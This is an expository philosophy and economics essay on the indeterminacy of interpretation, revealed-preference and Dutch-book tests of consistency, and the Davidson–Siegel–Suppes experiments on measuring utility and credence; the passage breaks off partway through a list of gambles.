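Chomsky thought that Quine had concluded too much from the fact that several translations fit the evidence. Several physical theories always fit the evidence too, and nobody concludes that there is no fact about tables and trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the difference between underdetermination and indeterminacy. Two translators can accept the same complete theory of nature and still translate a foreigner's scientific talk differently. One translates it so that the foreigner accepts their theory, and the other so that he accepts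 a rival theory with the same observable consequences. On Quine's view, the physical facts fix all the facts there are, but they do not settle which translation is correct, so there is no fact about which one is.

This argument assumes that the only physical facts relevant to translation are the foreigner's dispositions to assent and dissent. Robert Kirk objected that the argument does not establish indeterminacy unless we already assume that these dispositions fail to fix a translation, and that this assumption makes the premise about rival physical theories unnecessary. Someone who thinks the workings of the brain matter to what people mean will say that Quine has left out some of the physical facts.

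Davidson also moved from underdetermination to indeterminacy, but drew a milder conclusion. Gross (2012) explains in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* that, on Davidson's view, if two theories fit all of the radical interpreter's evidence equally well, they capture the same facts, because nothing about meaning lies beyond that evidence. Davidson compared such theories to reports of a parcel's weight in grams and in ounces. The numbers differ, but they describe the same weight, and the choice of unit does not make weight any less real.

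Reports in grams and ounces agree about which of two parcels is heavier, and about whether one is twice as heavy as the other. The comparison with units of measurement is reassuring because of this agreement, and a simple rule for converting one description into another would not be enough. We can convert a description of a woman who wants to stay dry into a description of one who wants to get wet by reversing her desires and her way of acting on them, but nobody would say that the two descriptions report the same desires in different units.

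Moving the references of words comes closest to a change of unit. On either interpretation, "Rome is a city in Italy" is true in the same circumstances, and so are the speaker's beliefs about Rome. Even here, Gross reports an objection from Lepore and Ludwig that Davidson's view requires the interpreter to treat certain sentences of his own language as equivalent although he knows they are not. An English speaker knows that a sentence about Rome does not mean the same as one about an area 100 miles to the south. Davidson could answer that the speaker must keep one interpretation of his own words fixed while he interprets someone else's. That explains how the speaker can go on using both schemes, but not why a thought about Rome seems so plainly to be about Rome.

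The alternatives for credence differ by more than a change of unit. Zynda's numbers from 1 to 10 at least preserve the order of an agent's opinions, but the Bolker–Jeffrey transformation may not. Suppose s in the example above is "It will rain", with a credence of 0.25, and the agent has the same credence that two coins will both land heads, which doesn't matter to her at all. The transformation raises her credence in rain to 0.4 and leaves her credence in two heads at 0.25, so the two descriptions differ on whether she thinks rain is likelier than two heads. The two rows of the umbrella table similarly differ on whether she thinks rain is less likely than not. Reversed goals are even further from a change of unit, because they affect what the agent is trying to do.

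If the speaker who calls emeralds "blue" uses the word for all green things, we have good reason to say that she means green by it, since otherwise we would have to attribute a vast number of mistakes to her. But suppose she differs from us only about emeralds and a few turquoise stones. Then she may draw the line between blue and green in a slightly different place, or she may be slightly wrong about the stones. It is easier to believe that no fact settles which of these is true than that no fact settles whether she expects rain.

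The woman herself presumably knows whether she does. Some of Quine's critics, including Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock, objected that indeterminacy would deprive people of this knowledge of their own minds. Lepore and Ludwig make a related argument against Davidson: if someone knows her own thoughts without studying her behaviour, then one of two interpretations that fit her behaviour may still be right and the other wrong. Gross replies that this does not follow. Davidson can accept that she knows her opinion without using the interpreter's evidence, and still deny that what she knows could ever conflict with the results of a complete radical interpretation. The interpreter's evidence can be enough even if she doesn't rely on it herself.

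That defends Davidson's view from the objection without giving a reason to accept it. Gross himself thinks psycholinguistics and neuroscience may provide evidence about meaning that neither the speaker nor a radical interpreter can easily observe. The case for indeterminacy is even weaker for credences, because the woman's surprise at rain and her ranking of hypothetical options are also evidence. Even for an interpretationist, only what all such evidence leaves open could be indeterminate.

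### What might narrow the field

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis proposed six constraints on how an interpreter should get from the physical facts about a person, Karl, to Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis wanted to settle the beliefs and desires first because he thought Davidson had relied too much on language.

Lewis's rationalisation principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. This excludes the hypotheses that Karl wants nothing and that he always does what he least wants. But the principle fits badly with cases in which people act against their own judgement, like the man who went back to move the branch. It also fails to exclude the absurd hypothesis that Karl wants to do exactly what he does, which would give him an excellent reason for every act. To exclude this, Lewis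 needs his principle of charity, on which Karl should believe and want what he ought to, given his circumstances. Somebody with an ordinary upbringing wants to be dry or to have breakfast, not to carry out one enormous list of movements. Charity also counts against attributing a low credence in rain to Karl when he has just read a reliable forecast of rain. But the interpreter judges what Karl ought to believe and want, so charity can hide a real difference between them.

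Three of Lewis's other constraints deal with language. Under the principle of truthfulness, Karl asserts only what he thinks very probable. If he can see that an emerald is green and says it is "blue", this favours interpreting his word as meaning green. The interpreter must make allowances for lies and jokes, and so needs to know something about Karl's aims already. The manifestation principle requires Karl's attitudes to show in his behaviour, particularly in what he is disposed to say. What he says could reveal whether his credence in rain is 0.2 or 0.5, but Lewis makes an exception for self-deception, and we must first know what Karl's words mean. The principle of generativity requires a finite set of reasonably simple and uniform rules for meaning. It excludes an interpretation that adds a pointless condition to every word. But if simplicity depends on the language in which we state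 the rules, we need a reason to prefer one language to another.

The triangle principle requires Karl's meanings and attitudes to stay the same whether an English or an Italian interpreter describes them. This catches translation errors but does little to help us choose between rival interpretations, since each can be translated from English into Italian.

Lewis accepted that some mild indeterminacy would remain, for example about whether "gavagai" applies to lasting rabbits or to brief stages of them. But he did not believe that radically different sets of beliefs and desires could satisfy all six constraints perfectly. He said that any such case would show that we had not yet found all the constraints, which makes his claim almost impossible to refute.

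Richard Grandy had proposed a different rule in "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973). Under his *principle of humanity*, an interpreter should attribute to a person relations among beliefs, desires and surroundings that are as similar to our own as possible. Grandy imagines that Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man drinking a martini is a philosopher in the garden, out of Paul's sight. An interpreter who only maximised true beliefs would take Paul to be talking about the man in the garden. The principle of humanity leads to the more sensible interpretation, that Paul is talking about the man in front of him and has made a mistake any of us might have made.

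Grandy's principle of humanity counts against interpretations on which people plan as badly as possible, or value a theatre ticket more when a drawer contains an even number of pencils, because we are not like that. Its weakness is that it uses similarity to us as the standard. It might make an unusual person, or a creature with orderly but alien interests, seem much more familiar than they are. People also disagree about what is normal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They conclude that people who agree in their interpretations must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Grandy's principle may accurately describe some of those assumptions, but that would not show that they are true of the person we are interpreting.

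Lewis later added a constraint that does not depend on similarity to the interpreter. He was answering Hilary Putnam, who had argued that even an ideal theory leaves the reference of its words open. If we add a sentence explaining what the words refer to, its own words need interpreting too. Lewis replied that some properties are more *natural* than others, whatever we say about them, and that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use. He used Nelson Goodman's example of "grue", which applies to green things up to some future date and to blue things afterwards. Everything a speaker has said so far about green emeralds fits both green and grue. But green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not, so green is the more natural candidate and the word "green" refers to it. Whole rabbits are likewise better candidates than undetached rabbit parts, and Rome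 is a better candidate than an area defined by its distance from Rome.

Lewis's appeal to naturalness relies on a distinction he took as basic, between perfectly natural properties and the rest. Everyday words such as "umbrella" and "city" hardly stand for perfectly natural properties, so he needs degrees of naturalness and a way to balance them against fit with use. Naturalness also gives little help in fixing numbers such as credences. A credence of 0.2 in rain and one of 0.5 are both about rain, so neither involves a less natural property than the other.

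Robert Williams, in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), tries to explain why the sensible interpretation is correct without simply adding naturalness as a further requirement. He first explains the contents of perceptions and intentions by the biological functions of those states. The correct interpretation of someone's beliefs and desires is then the one that makes her most reasonable, given what she perceives and does. By "reasonable" he means more than consistent. Someone who has seen many green emeralds ought to expect the next one to be green, and if she expected it to be grue, she could be consistent but would be reasoning badly. An interpretation in terms of grue is therefore worse than one in terms of green. The same standard excludes the interpretation on which the woman's only goal is to do whatever she does.

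This account requires facts about what people have reason to believe and want, and those facts can't depend on what people believe and want, or the account would be circular. It also makes content depend on biological function, so a creature with no evolutionary history and no other source of functions would perceive and intend nothing, even if it behaved exactly as we do.

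## When a set of observations fits a theory

Charity, naturalness and the other constraints help an interpreter choose among interpretations that all fit the evidence, but sometimes none fits. To check whether any does, an interpreter needs a formal theory of how attitudes combine, an empirical interpretation of the theory's terms, and a finite set of observations of one agent. The set is *consistently interpreted* if at least one assignment of attitudes allowed by the theory yields every observation in it. Economists call a set of choices that meets this condition *rationalisable*.

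One theory can have several empirical interpretations. In *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) treat indifference between two gambles as a basic term. An experimenter might count a person as indifferent if she accepts each gamble half the time, or might narrow down the point of indifference by recording which gambles she prefers, as Davidson and Suppes did in their 1954 experiment with Siegel. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) count a single unit of text from a language model, such as "A" or "B", as its choice.

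Davidson and Suppes also wanted a theory that could be tested with a finite number of choices, unlike Ramsey's and Savage's. Their theory assumes a short list of outcomes equally spaced in utility. Economists later developed tests that don't require equal spacing. These tests determine whether some complete set of attitudes would yield all the choices the agent happens to have made.

The definition requires a single assignment that fits all the observations, which is a stronger condition than each observation fitting some assignment. Any single purchase fits some utility function, just as the woman's taking her umbrella fits many combinations of credence and utility. An inconsistency arises only from several responses together, so there may be no answer to the question of which one was wrong.

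### Testing purchases

Suppose a woman has £9 to spend on fruit on Monday, when apples cost £2 and pears £1. She buys four apples and one pear, written (4,1). On Tuesday apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she spends £9 on (1,4).

On Monday, (1,4) would have cost only £6. She could have bought it and spent the other £3 on one more apple and one more pear. So if she always prefers more fruit to less, (4,1) must have a higher utility for her than (1,4). But on Tuesday, (4,1) would have cost only £6, and by the same reasoning (1,4) must have the higher utility. No utility function that always increases with the amount of fruit fits both purchases.

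The general test uses *revealed preference*. If an agent buys bundle x when bundle y costs no more, x is revealed preferred to y. If y costs less, x is strictly revealed preferred to y. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* forbids cycles in which a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y and y is strictly revealed preferred to x.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when it fits some continuous, increasing utility function. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a proof that shows how to construct the function. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the bundles and p₁, p₂ and so on the price lists, the axiom guarantees that there are numbers u and positive numbers λ such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

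uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ),

where p·x is the cost of x at prices p. The utility of any bundle x can then be the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

Suppose the woman had bought (1,7) on Monday and (7,1) on Tuesday instead. She would again have spent £9 each time, but each bundle would have cost £15 on the other day, so neither would be revealed preferred to the other. If we set both u's to 9 and both λ's to 1, the construction makes the utility of a apples and b pears the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b. On Monday the fruit cost £(2a + b), so no bundle she could have bought for £9 had a utility above 9, and (1,7) has exactly 9. The same holds for (7,1) on Tuesday. Many other functions fit these purchases too.

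The theorem also shows that some assumptions about utility can't be tested on their own with a finite set of purchases. If the purchases fit any increasing utility function, they also fit a concave one, on which further helpings of the same mixture of goods never add more utility than earlier ones did. The purchases therefore can't refute concavity without also refuting the rest of the theory.

### Testing stated credences

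A woman reports a credence of 0.6 that it will rain in London tomorrow, 0.7 that it will rain in Paris, and 0.2 that it will rain in both. The probability of rain in at least one of the cities is 0.6 + 0.7 minus the probability of rain in both. This total cannot exceed 1, so the probability of rain in both must be at least 0.3. Her three credences are therefore incoherent, although any two of them are coherent. If she had said 0.3 instead of 0.2, her credences would fit a probability of 0.3 for rain in both cities, 0.3 for London only, 0.4 for Paris only and 0 for neither.

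Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, proved that credences fit a probability function exactly when nobody can make a *Dutch book* against them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose her money whatever happens. For example, a bookmaker sells her a ticket for 60p that pays £1 if it rains in London, and another for 70p that pays £1 if it rains in Paris. He also buys from her, for 20p, a ticket that pays him £1 if it rains in both. She has paid a net £1.10. If it rains in both cities, she collects £2 and pays out £1, so she loses 10p. If it rains in only one, she collects £1 and again loses 10p. If it rains in neither, she loses the full £1.10.

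*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest loss that a bookmaker can guarantee per pound staked. In this example, the loss is 10p on three £1 tickets, or about 0.033 per pound. Moving each credence by that amount, to about 0.567, 0.667 and 0.233, would make them coherent.

If someone stated these credences but refused to bet, the Dutch book would be a poor prediction of her behaviour, though the three numbers would still not fit any probability function. The bets matter only if, under the empirical interpretation, a stated credence is the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket.

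### Testing beliefs and desires together

Even if an agent's credences are coherent and her purchases satisfy the generalised axiom, her choices may not fit any single combination of belief and desire. Suppose a shop sells tickets that pay £10 if it rains tomorrow and tickets that pay £10 if it stays dry. Rain tickets cost £6 and dry tickets £3, and a woman buys four rain tickets and one dry ticket. An hour later both kinds cost £5, and she buys ten rain tickets and twenty dry ones.

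Her purchases satisfy the axiom, because she spent only £27 the first time and the later bundle would have cost £120 at that time. But she first bought more rain tickets than dry ones, although rain tickets cost twice as much. If an extra pound is never worth more to her when she is richer, her credence in rain must have been at least 2/3. An hour later, when both kinds of ticket cost the same, she bought more dry ones, so her credence in rain must have been at most 1/2. Andrews describes a general test of this kind, which Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. The woman's purchases still fit the theory if the utility of money may depend on the weather, or if she heard a new forecast in between.

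### What a failure shows

When no assignment fits, the theory may be wrong, the empirical interpretation may be wrong, or the agent may have changed. The woman who bought (4,1) and then (1,4) may not always want more fruit, which would make the theory wrong about her. She may have bought Tuesday's pears for a friend, in which case the purchase did not show which bundle she preferred for herself. Or she may have grown tired of apples overnight.

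Sometimes an experimenter can rule out one of these explanations. If people can store what they buy, a purchase may reflect what they already have at home. Reinhard Sippel therefore made his subjects consume everything they chose during the experiment. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) reports that 57 per cent of them still violated the axiom, although few did so severely. Sippel's result is harder to explain away than a similar one from supermarket records would be.

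Testing a weaker version of a theory can also help find which of its assumptions is at fault. Crawford and De Rock (2013), in *Empirical Revealed Preference*, give the example of economists who assume that people's tastes have a particular mathematical form. If purchases satisfy the generalised axiom but not the stricter conditions for that form, they are evidence against that form but not against consistent preferences in general.

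The observations may not all come from one agent. Crawford and De Rock describe a study that tested the purchases of many American shoppers as if one person had made them. No single utility function fitted, which is unsurprising because one shopper with unusual tastes would be enough to make the test fail. Other researchers have therefore looked for the smallest number of utility functions that would account for everybody's purchases. With a language model, it may be unclear what counts as one agent. Andrews recommends assigning the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because answers given in different roles need not agree.

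### Measuring a near miss

One violation is enough to fail the generalised axiom, however many other purchases satisfy it. Afriat proposed an *efficiency index* to measure how serious a failure is. We count x as revealed preferred to y only if y cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent on x, and then lower e from 1 until the cycles disappear. The agent who bought (4,1) and (1,4) spent £9 each time, when the other bundle would have cost £6. The cycle therefore remains until e falls to 6/9, so the index is 2/3, and on this measure she wasted a third of her budget.

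The index can miss a violation when two bundles cost exactly the same. If she bought (4,1) on Monday and (3,3) on Tuesday, she violated the axiom, because (3,3) would have cost £9 on Monday, the same as (4,1), and (4,1) would have cost only £6 on Tuesday. But lowering e even slightly below 1 removes Monday's comparison, so the index is 1, the same as if she had not violated the axiom. Andrews proves that if an experimenter draws the prices at random from a continuous range, such ties have probability zero.

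Another measure is how much a trader could make by exploiting the cycle. He could buy (1,4) for £6 at Monday's prices and sell it to her for £9 at Tuesday's, and do the reverse with (4,1). He would make £6, a third of the £18 she spent. This *money pump* measure also detects the violation with (3,3), where it is one sixth. But if she had bought 3.2 apples and 2.9 pears on Tuesday instead of three of each, there would be no violation, and the measure would drop from one sixth to zero.

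Such measures quantify the rough consistency that Davidson required, but they do not determine how much is enough. Experimenters often accept an efficiency index of 0.95. Andreoni and colleagues cite a study of choices among kinds of orange juice in which 30 per cent of subjects violated the axiom but only 15 per cent had an index below 0.95. A lower standard is also easier to pass by chance. In one test in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), someone choosing at random would pass 9 per cent of the time if no errors were allowed and 41 per cent of the time if two were.

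### How much a pass is worth

A set of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when a suitable utility function exists, so if the purchases pass Afriat's test, no further test of them could show that none exists. But the test may be easy to pass. In *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, Beatty and Crawford (2011) ask when passing is a triumph for the theory and when it means that "almost anything goes".

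One way to find out is to calculate how often a person choosing at random would fail, as Bronars (1987) proposed in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*. Suppose our shopper picks a point at random on each day's budget line, with fractions of fruit allowed. She violates the axiom only if she buys more than three apples on Monday and more than three pears on Tuesday. She could buy up to 4.5 apples on Monday, so she has a one in three chance of buying more than three, and the same chance with pears on Tuesday. She therefore fails only one time in nine. The purchases of (1,7) and (7,1) are even weaker evidence for the theory than this suggests, because once she had bought (1,7), nothing she bought on Tuesday could have violated the axiom.

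A test is more demanding when it uses more budgets and their lines cross where people tend to choose. But people do not choose uniformly at random, and someone with bad habits may rarely fail a test that random choosers often fail. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also simulate random behaviour by drawing from the choices that subjects actually made on each budget. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, reverse the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that a consumer behaves randomly. They conclude that she approximately maximises utility only if her purchases give them reason to reject that hypothesis.

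The German economist Reinhard Selten combined the pass rate and the difficulty of the test in a measure of *predictive success*, r − a, where r is the proportion of observations that fit the theory and a, the theory's *area*, is the proportion of all possible outcomes that would have fitted it. Suppose 100 people each choose between tea and coffee, between coffee and cocoa, and between cocoa and tea. Eight patterns of choice are possible, and two are circular. Suppose nobody's choices are circular, and 25 people prefer tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa. The table compares three theories of their choices. Its last column gives a related measure from *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva 2026), roughly the proportion by which a theory shortens a description of the data.

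| Theory | Patterns allowed | r | a | r − a | r/a | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers tea to coffee to cocoa | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 2 | −0.05 |
| Everyone has some transitive ranking | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.12 |
| Tastes may change before every choice | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The theory that tastes may change before every choice fits everyone, but it would have fitted them whatever drinks they chose, even if they had all tossed coins. Its perfect pass rate is therefore no evidence for it. The theory scores 0 on Selten's measure, the same as a theory that rules out every pattern of choices and so fits nobody.

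The measures rank the other two theories differently. The ratio r/a is higher for the theory about tea, which allows only one pattern, even though three quarters of the people do not fit it. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) points out that the ratio can rank a theory highly when it explains few people, because it would explain even fewer random choosers. Selten rejected the ratio because it is highest for a theory that predicts only the most probable outcome. His own measure is highest for a theory that predicts every outcome with an above-average probability, which seems a better compromise. Cueva's measure penalises large areas differently, and it ranks the theory about tea below a list of the data. On all three measures, the loosest theory does no better than chance.

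Some theories used in practice rule out very little. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) tests models in which people consider only some of their options. In its simulations, 96 per cent of random choosers fitted the simplest version, while none fitted the stricter versions. Other theories rule out nothing. If an interpreter may assign the same utility to every bundle, any set of purchases fits, because every choice is then as good as any other. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann show that any behaviour fits any goal if there is no limit on how the agent may plan.

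Incomplete records can have the same effect as a loose theory. Suppose the shopper who bought (4,1) and (1,4) also bought £4 worth of bread on Tuesday, at the same price as on Monday, but nobody recorded it. Tuesday's basket, including the bread, would have cost £10 on Monday, when she spent only £9, so the violation disappears. Crawford and De Rock report a proof by Hal Varian that if all the quantities or all the prices of one good are missing, there are always values for them that make the purchases fit. An interpreter has similar freedom to make behaviour fit if he may suppose that the agent cared about something unrecorded, and redescribing the options can also give him such freedom.

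### Predicting new choices

An interpreter tests a theory more strictly when he predicts choices he did not use to fit it. If he knows only that the shopper bought (4,1) on Monday, the axiom implies that on Tuesday she will buy fewer than three pears, although she could afford four and a half. When she buys four, the prediction fails. If she had bought (1,7) on Monday instead, the axiom would imply nothing about Tuesday. Crawford and De Rock explain that further observations can narrow the range of predicted choices but never widen it.

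A particular utility function makes more precise predictions than the theory does. Suppose that after buying (1,7) and (7,1) the shopper has £8, and each piece of fruit costs £1. The axiom requires only that she buy at least one apple and at least one pear. The function constructed earlier, the smaller of 2a + b and a + 2b, predicts that she will buy (4,4). If she buys (6,2), the interpreter must give up that function, but some other increasing function still fits all three purchases. So a failed prediction can refute one ascription of desires without refuting the theory.

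Prediction does not fully solve the problem of loose theories, because a flexible theory can also predict well. Cueva simulated people who valued 50 gambles with some random error. Some followed expected utility theory, and others followed a rival theory on which people maximise a sum with distorted probability weights. Both theories had two adjustable numbers, but the rival could fit many more patterns. Cueva fitted the theories to part of each simulated person's data and tested their predictions on the rest. This procedure identified the rival theory more than 99 per cent of the time when it was true, but identified expected utility theory only 68 per cent of the time when that was true, because the adjustable numbers were hard to estimate from these gambles, which made its predictions unstable. Cueva prefers to score each theory by how well it fits all of a person's data, less a penalty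 for the range of data the theory could fit. This method identified the true theory 99 per cent of the time in both cases.

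## The Stanford experiments on choice under risk

At Harvard in 1948 and 1949, Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, ran the first published experiment to measure utility from real gambles. They made only a few predictions about new choices. Moscati describes their game in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. A player saw five numbers, such as 66431, and the amount of a prize. She could decline to play, or roll five dice and try to beat the numbers by the rules of poker dice. She won the prize if she beat them and lost 5 cents if she didn't.

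Mosteller and Nogee assigned a utility of 0 to declining a bet and −1 to losing 5 cents. They varied the prize until the player accepted half the time, and took her to be indifferent at that point. If her chance of winning was one third, for example, the prize x satisfied u(x)/3 − 2/3 = 0, so its utility was 2. They then used these utilities to predict choices in a harder game with two sets of numbers to beat. They found the predictions "not so good as might be hoped", though right in their general direction.

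Davidson and Suppes wanted to improve on this. Neither had run an experiment, so they brought in Siegel, who was finishing a doctorate in psychology at Stanford. The three ran their own experiment in 1954 and published it as a technical report in 1955 and as a book in 1957.

### Assigning utilities and testing them

Davidson, Siegel and Suppes made three criticisms of the Harvard design in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955). The most important was that assigning utilities does not test them. Suppose the procedure gives four prizes the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3. These numbers imply that the step from the first prize to the second is as large as the step from the third to the fourth. The player should therefore be indifferent between an even chance of the first or fourth prize and an even chance of the second or third. The equal steps are only an assumption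 until someone offers her gambles like these. Mosteller and Nogee did test some predictions, but they did not specify which, so it was unclear what the success of those predictions would have shown.

Their second criticism was that nearly every choice was between gambling and not gambling. If a player enjoys or dislikes gambling for its own sake, this feeling affects every measurement. The third was that Mosteller and Nogee assumed their players' credences matched the true odds. Mosteller and Nogee acknowledged that they could equally well have assumed that utility was proportional to money and used the same data to calculate credences.

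### A die with nonsense syllables

The Stanford experimenters used Ramsey's method, so they first needed an event to which subjects gave a credence of one half. This was hard to find because most subjects preferred one side of a coin to the other, and preferred odd to even numbers on a die or the reverse. The experimenters finally had a die made with the syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, hoping that nobody would have feelings about either. All nineteen subjects passed the test, which was to bet on whichever syllable paid one cent more.

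The subjects were male students who had applied for office work or yard cleaning at a dollar an hour. When one arrived, the experimenters told him he could gamble with his two dollars' pay instead. He then chose between pairs of gambles such as "win 5 cents on ZOJ, lose 10 on ZEJ" and "win 16 on ZOJ, lose 22 on ZEJ". Pilot studies had shown that a run of wins or losses changed people's answers, so in the main part of the experiment nobody rolled the die until the subject had made all his choices.

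A subject who maximises expected utility compares only the sums of the utilities in each gamble, because they give the two syllables equal credence. The experimenters set the utility of losing 4 cents at −1 and of winning 6 cents at +1, and looked for four more amounts, c, d, f and g. The table shows the gambles between which the subject had to be indifferent, with all amounts in cents. The last two columns give the results for Subject 1 and the amounts for someone who cared only about average winnings.

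| Amount | Gambles compared | Utility | Subject 1 | Money only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | "6 or c" and "−4 for certain" | −3 | −11 to −10 | −14 |
| d | "6 or −4" and "d or c" | +3 | 11 to 12 | 16 |
| f | "d or f" and "6 or c" | −5 | −18 to −15 | −24 |
| g | "g or f" and "6 or −4" | +5 | 14 to 18 | 26 |

In the first row, for example, 1 + u(c) must equal −2, so u(c) is −3. The experimenters could not observe indifference directly, so they looked for the point where the subject switched from one gamble to the other. In the report's example, a subject chooses between "12 or x" and "6 or −11". He takes the first gamble when x is −17 and the second when x is −18, so his point of indifference is between these amounts. Each new range depends on the earlier ones, so the uncertainty grows. One subject's range for g ran from 10 to 23 cents.

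Up to this point, almost nothing a subject did could count against the theory. Once the experimenters had a range for f, they could test the theory by finding c a second time, comparing "6 or f" with "−4 or c", since 1 − 5 = −1 − 3. If the subject had a utility function, the new range for c had to contain the old one. Three further checks worked in the same way.

For Subject 1, −4, 6 and 11 cents have utilities of −1, 1 and 3. The theory therefore predicts that he will switch from "6 or 11" to "−4 or x" when x has a utility of about 5, because −1 + 5 = 1 + 3. His other choices had placed that amount between 14 and 18 cents, and he did switch within that range. Someone who considered only average winnings would have waited until x reached 21, because −4 + 21 = 6 + 11. At 20 cents, the theory predicts that Subject 1 will choose "−4 or x", even though it is worth 8 cents on average and "6 or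 11" is worth 8.5.

### Why the theory uses a finite list

These measurements apply the finite axiom system that Davidson and Suppes published in 1956, which uses a short list of equally spaced outcomes. The equal spacing is a structure axiom, so the experimenter has to find outcomes that satisfy it.

The system also excludes choices between a gamble and a certain prize, because a liking or dislike of gambling could affect them. The list must then contain at least five outcomes for the agent's preferences to fix his utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Call the outcomes 1 to 5, from best to worst. If he is indifferent between "1 or 4" and "2 or 3", the first gap in utility (between 1 and 2) equals the third (between 3 and 4). If he is indifferent between "2 or 5" and "3 or 4", the second gap equals the fourth. If he is also indifferent between "1 or 5" and "2 or 4", the first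 gap equals the fourth, so all four are equal. With only four outcomes, no permitted choice would reveal the size of the middle gap.

The system's conditions on credences are weaker than the laws of probability. An agent's credences in an event and its negation must add up to 1, and he must have at least as much credence in "red or blue" as in "red". But his credence in "red or blue" need not be the sum of his credences in "red" and in "blue". Davidson and colleagues left out that condition partly because earlier experiments suggested that people often violate it. An agent might therefore pass their test and still be open to a Dutch book.

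### Fifteen subjects out of nineteen

The utility hypothesis held for fifteen of the nineteen subjects. Of the other four, two disliked gambling with their pay and would have preferred the work they had come for. The remaining two were very tense, asked for advice and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically.

When a check failed, the experimenters concluded that "the total pattern of the subject's responses was inconsistent", not that the subject had made a mistake in that particular response. An early careless answer about c, for example, would affect every later offer, and the problem might not appear until the experimenters tried to find c again. They also did not trust the responses before the failure merely because those were consistent with one another.

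The result of fifteen out of nineteen is less impressive than it looks. Despite the finite theory, the first row of the table compares a gamble with a certain loss, so a subject who enjoyed gambling would give a misleading value for c. If the first check failed, the experimenters moved c by a cent and worked through the sequence again. They did this for a third of the subjects, and twice for one of them. The adjustment has a sensible motive, but for these subjects the first check helped to set the numbers instead of testing them. The experimenters also did not work out how often someone choosing at random would have passed, so we cannot calculate Selten's measure of predictive success.

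The experimenters compared the theory with a serious rival, the hypothesis that people maximise their average winnings. That hypothesis would have explained the choices of only three of the fifteen subjects. Most of the others overvalued small wins and were cautious about small losses. So the theory fitted choices that a simpler rule did not explain.

The experimenters listed further weaknesses. Each offer depended on earlier answers, so different subjects received different offers, and a subject could notice that someone was looking for the point at which he would switch. The experimenter also knew which answer would confirm the theory.

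### Credences and second sessions

Seven of the fifteen subjects went on to a second die, which could land on only four sides. The experimenters measured their credence that a particular side would come up. Suppose a subject is indifferent between "d if it comes up, x if not" and "c if it comes up, 6 if not". If his credence is s, then

3s + u(x)(1 − s) = −3s + (1 − s), so s = (1 − u(x))/(7 − u(x)).

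His credence is 0.25 if x has a utility of −1, and 0.2 if x has a utility of −0.5. Two other sets of prizes gave separate measurements of the same credence.

For five of the seven subjects, the three ranges had some value in common. Subject 5's were 0.19 to 0.21, 0.10 to 0.25 and 0.13 to 0.27, which all fit a credence of 0.2. Subject 12's first range began at 0.41 and his third ended at 0.35, so no single credence fitted his choices. Four of the five subjects whose ranges shared a value had a credence below 0.25, which suggests that Mosteller and Nogee should not have assumed that their subjects' credences matched the true odds. The experimenters included these results mainly to illustrate the method, and the results support little else because the subjects were so few and the ranges so wide.

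Eight subjects repeated the measurement of utility after a few days or weeks, and two of them did so twice. The report compares 48 pairs of ranges from different sessions. The ranges overlapped in 42 pairs, and in 23 of these they were identical. Of the six pairs that did not overlap, four came from one subject, a foreign student who had some difficulty with English, and in the other two the discrepancy was one cent.

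These totals slightly overstate the support for the theory. Both subjects who came a third time repeated their second set of choices exactly, so comparing their first and third sessions gives the same result as comparing their first and second. Between the first and second sessions alone, 26 of 32 pairs of ranges overlapped and 14 were identical. That is still good evidence that most of these preferences lasted for weeks, especially as three subjects reproduced all four ranges exactly without being reminded of their earlier answers.

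### Choices that vary

The method assumed that a subject would always make the same choice between the same two gambles. That was true of the Stanford subjects within a session, but Mosteller and Nogee's players had often changed their minds. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, included such variation in the theory. Jacob Marschak, an economist, had helped make expected utility theory respectable in his field.

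Let P(a, b) be the probability that someone chooses a when offered a and b, and let u(a) be the utility of a to that person. According to the theory, P(a, b) is at least as great as P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) is at least as great as u(c) − u(d). So the more reliably a person chooses one option over another, the greater the difference in their utility. This rule fails for easy choices. Everyone always takes 6 cents over 5, and $5,000 over nothing, so the rule implies that the two differences in utility are equal, which they hardly are. Davidson and Marschak therefore compared gambles with nearly the same average winnings.

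The theory implies two conditions on choices among any three options. Suppose someone chooses a over b with probability 0.6, and b over c with probability 0.7. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires her to choose a over c with probability at least 0.5. The strong version requires at least 0.7, the larger of the two probabilities.

They tested the same conditions for differences in utility. A subject might see three cards, each offering two gambles on an even chance:

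- "−6 or 24" against "5 or 13"
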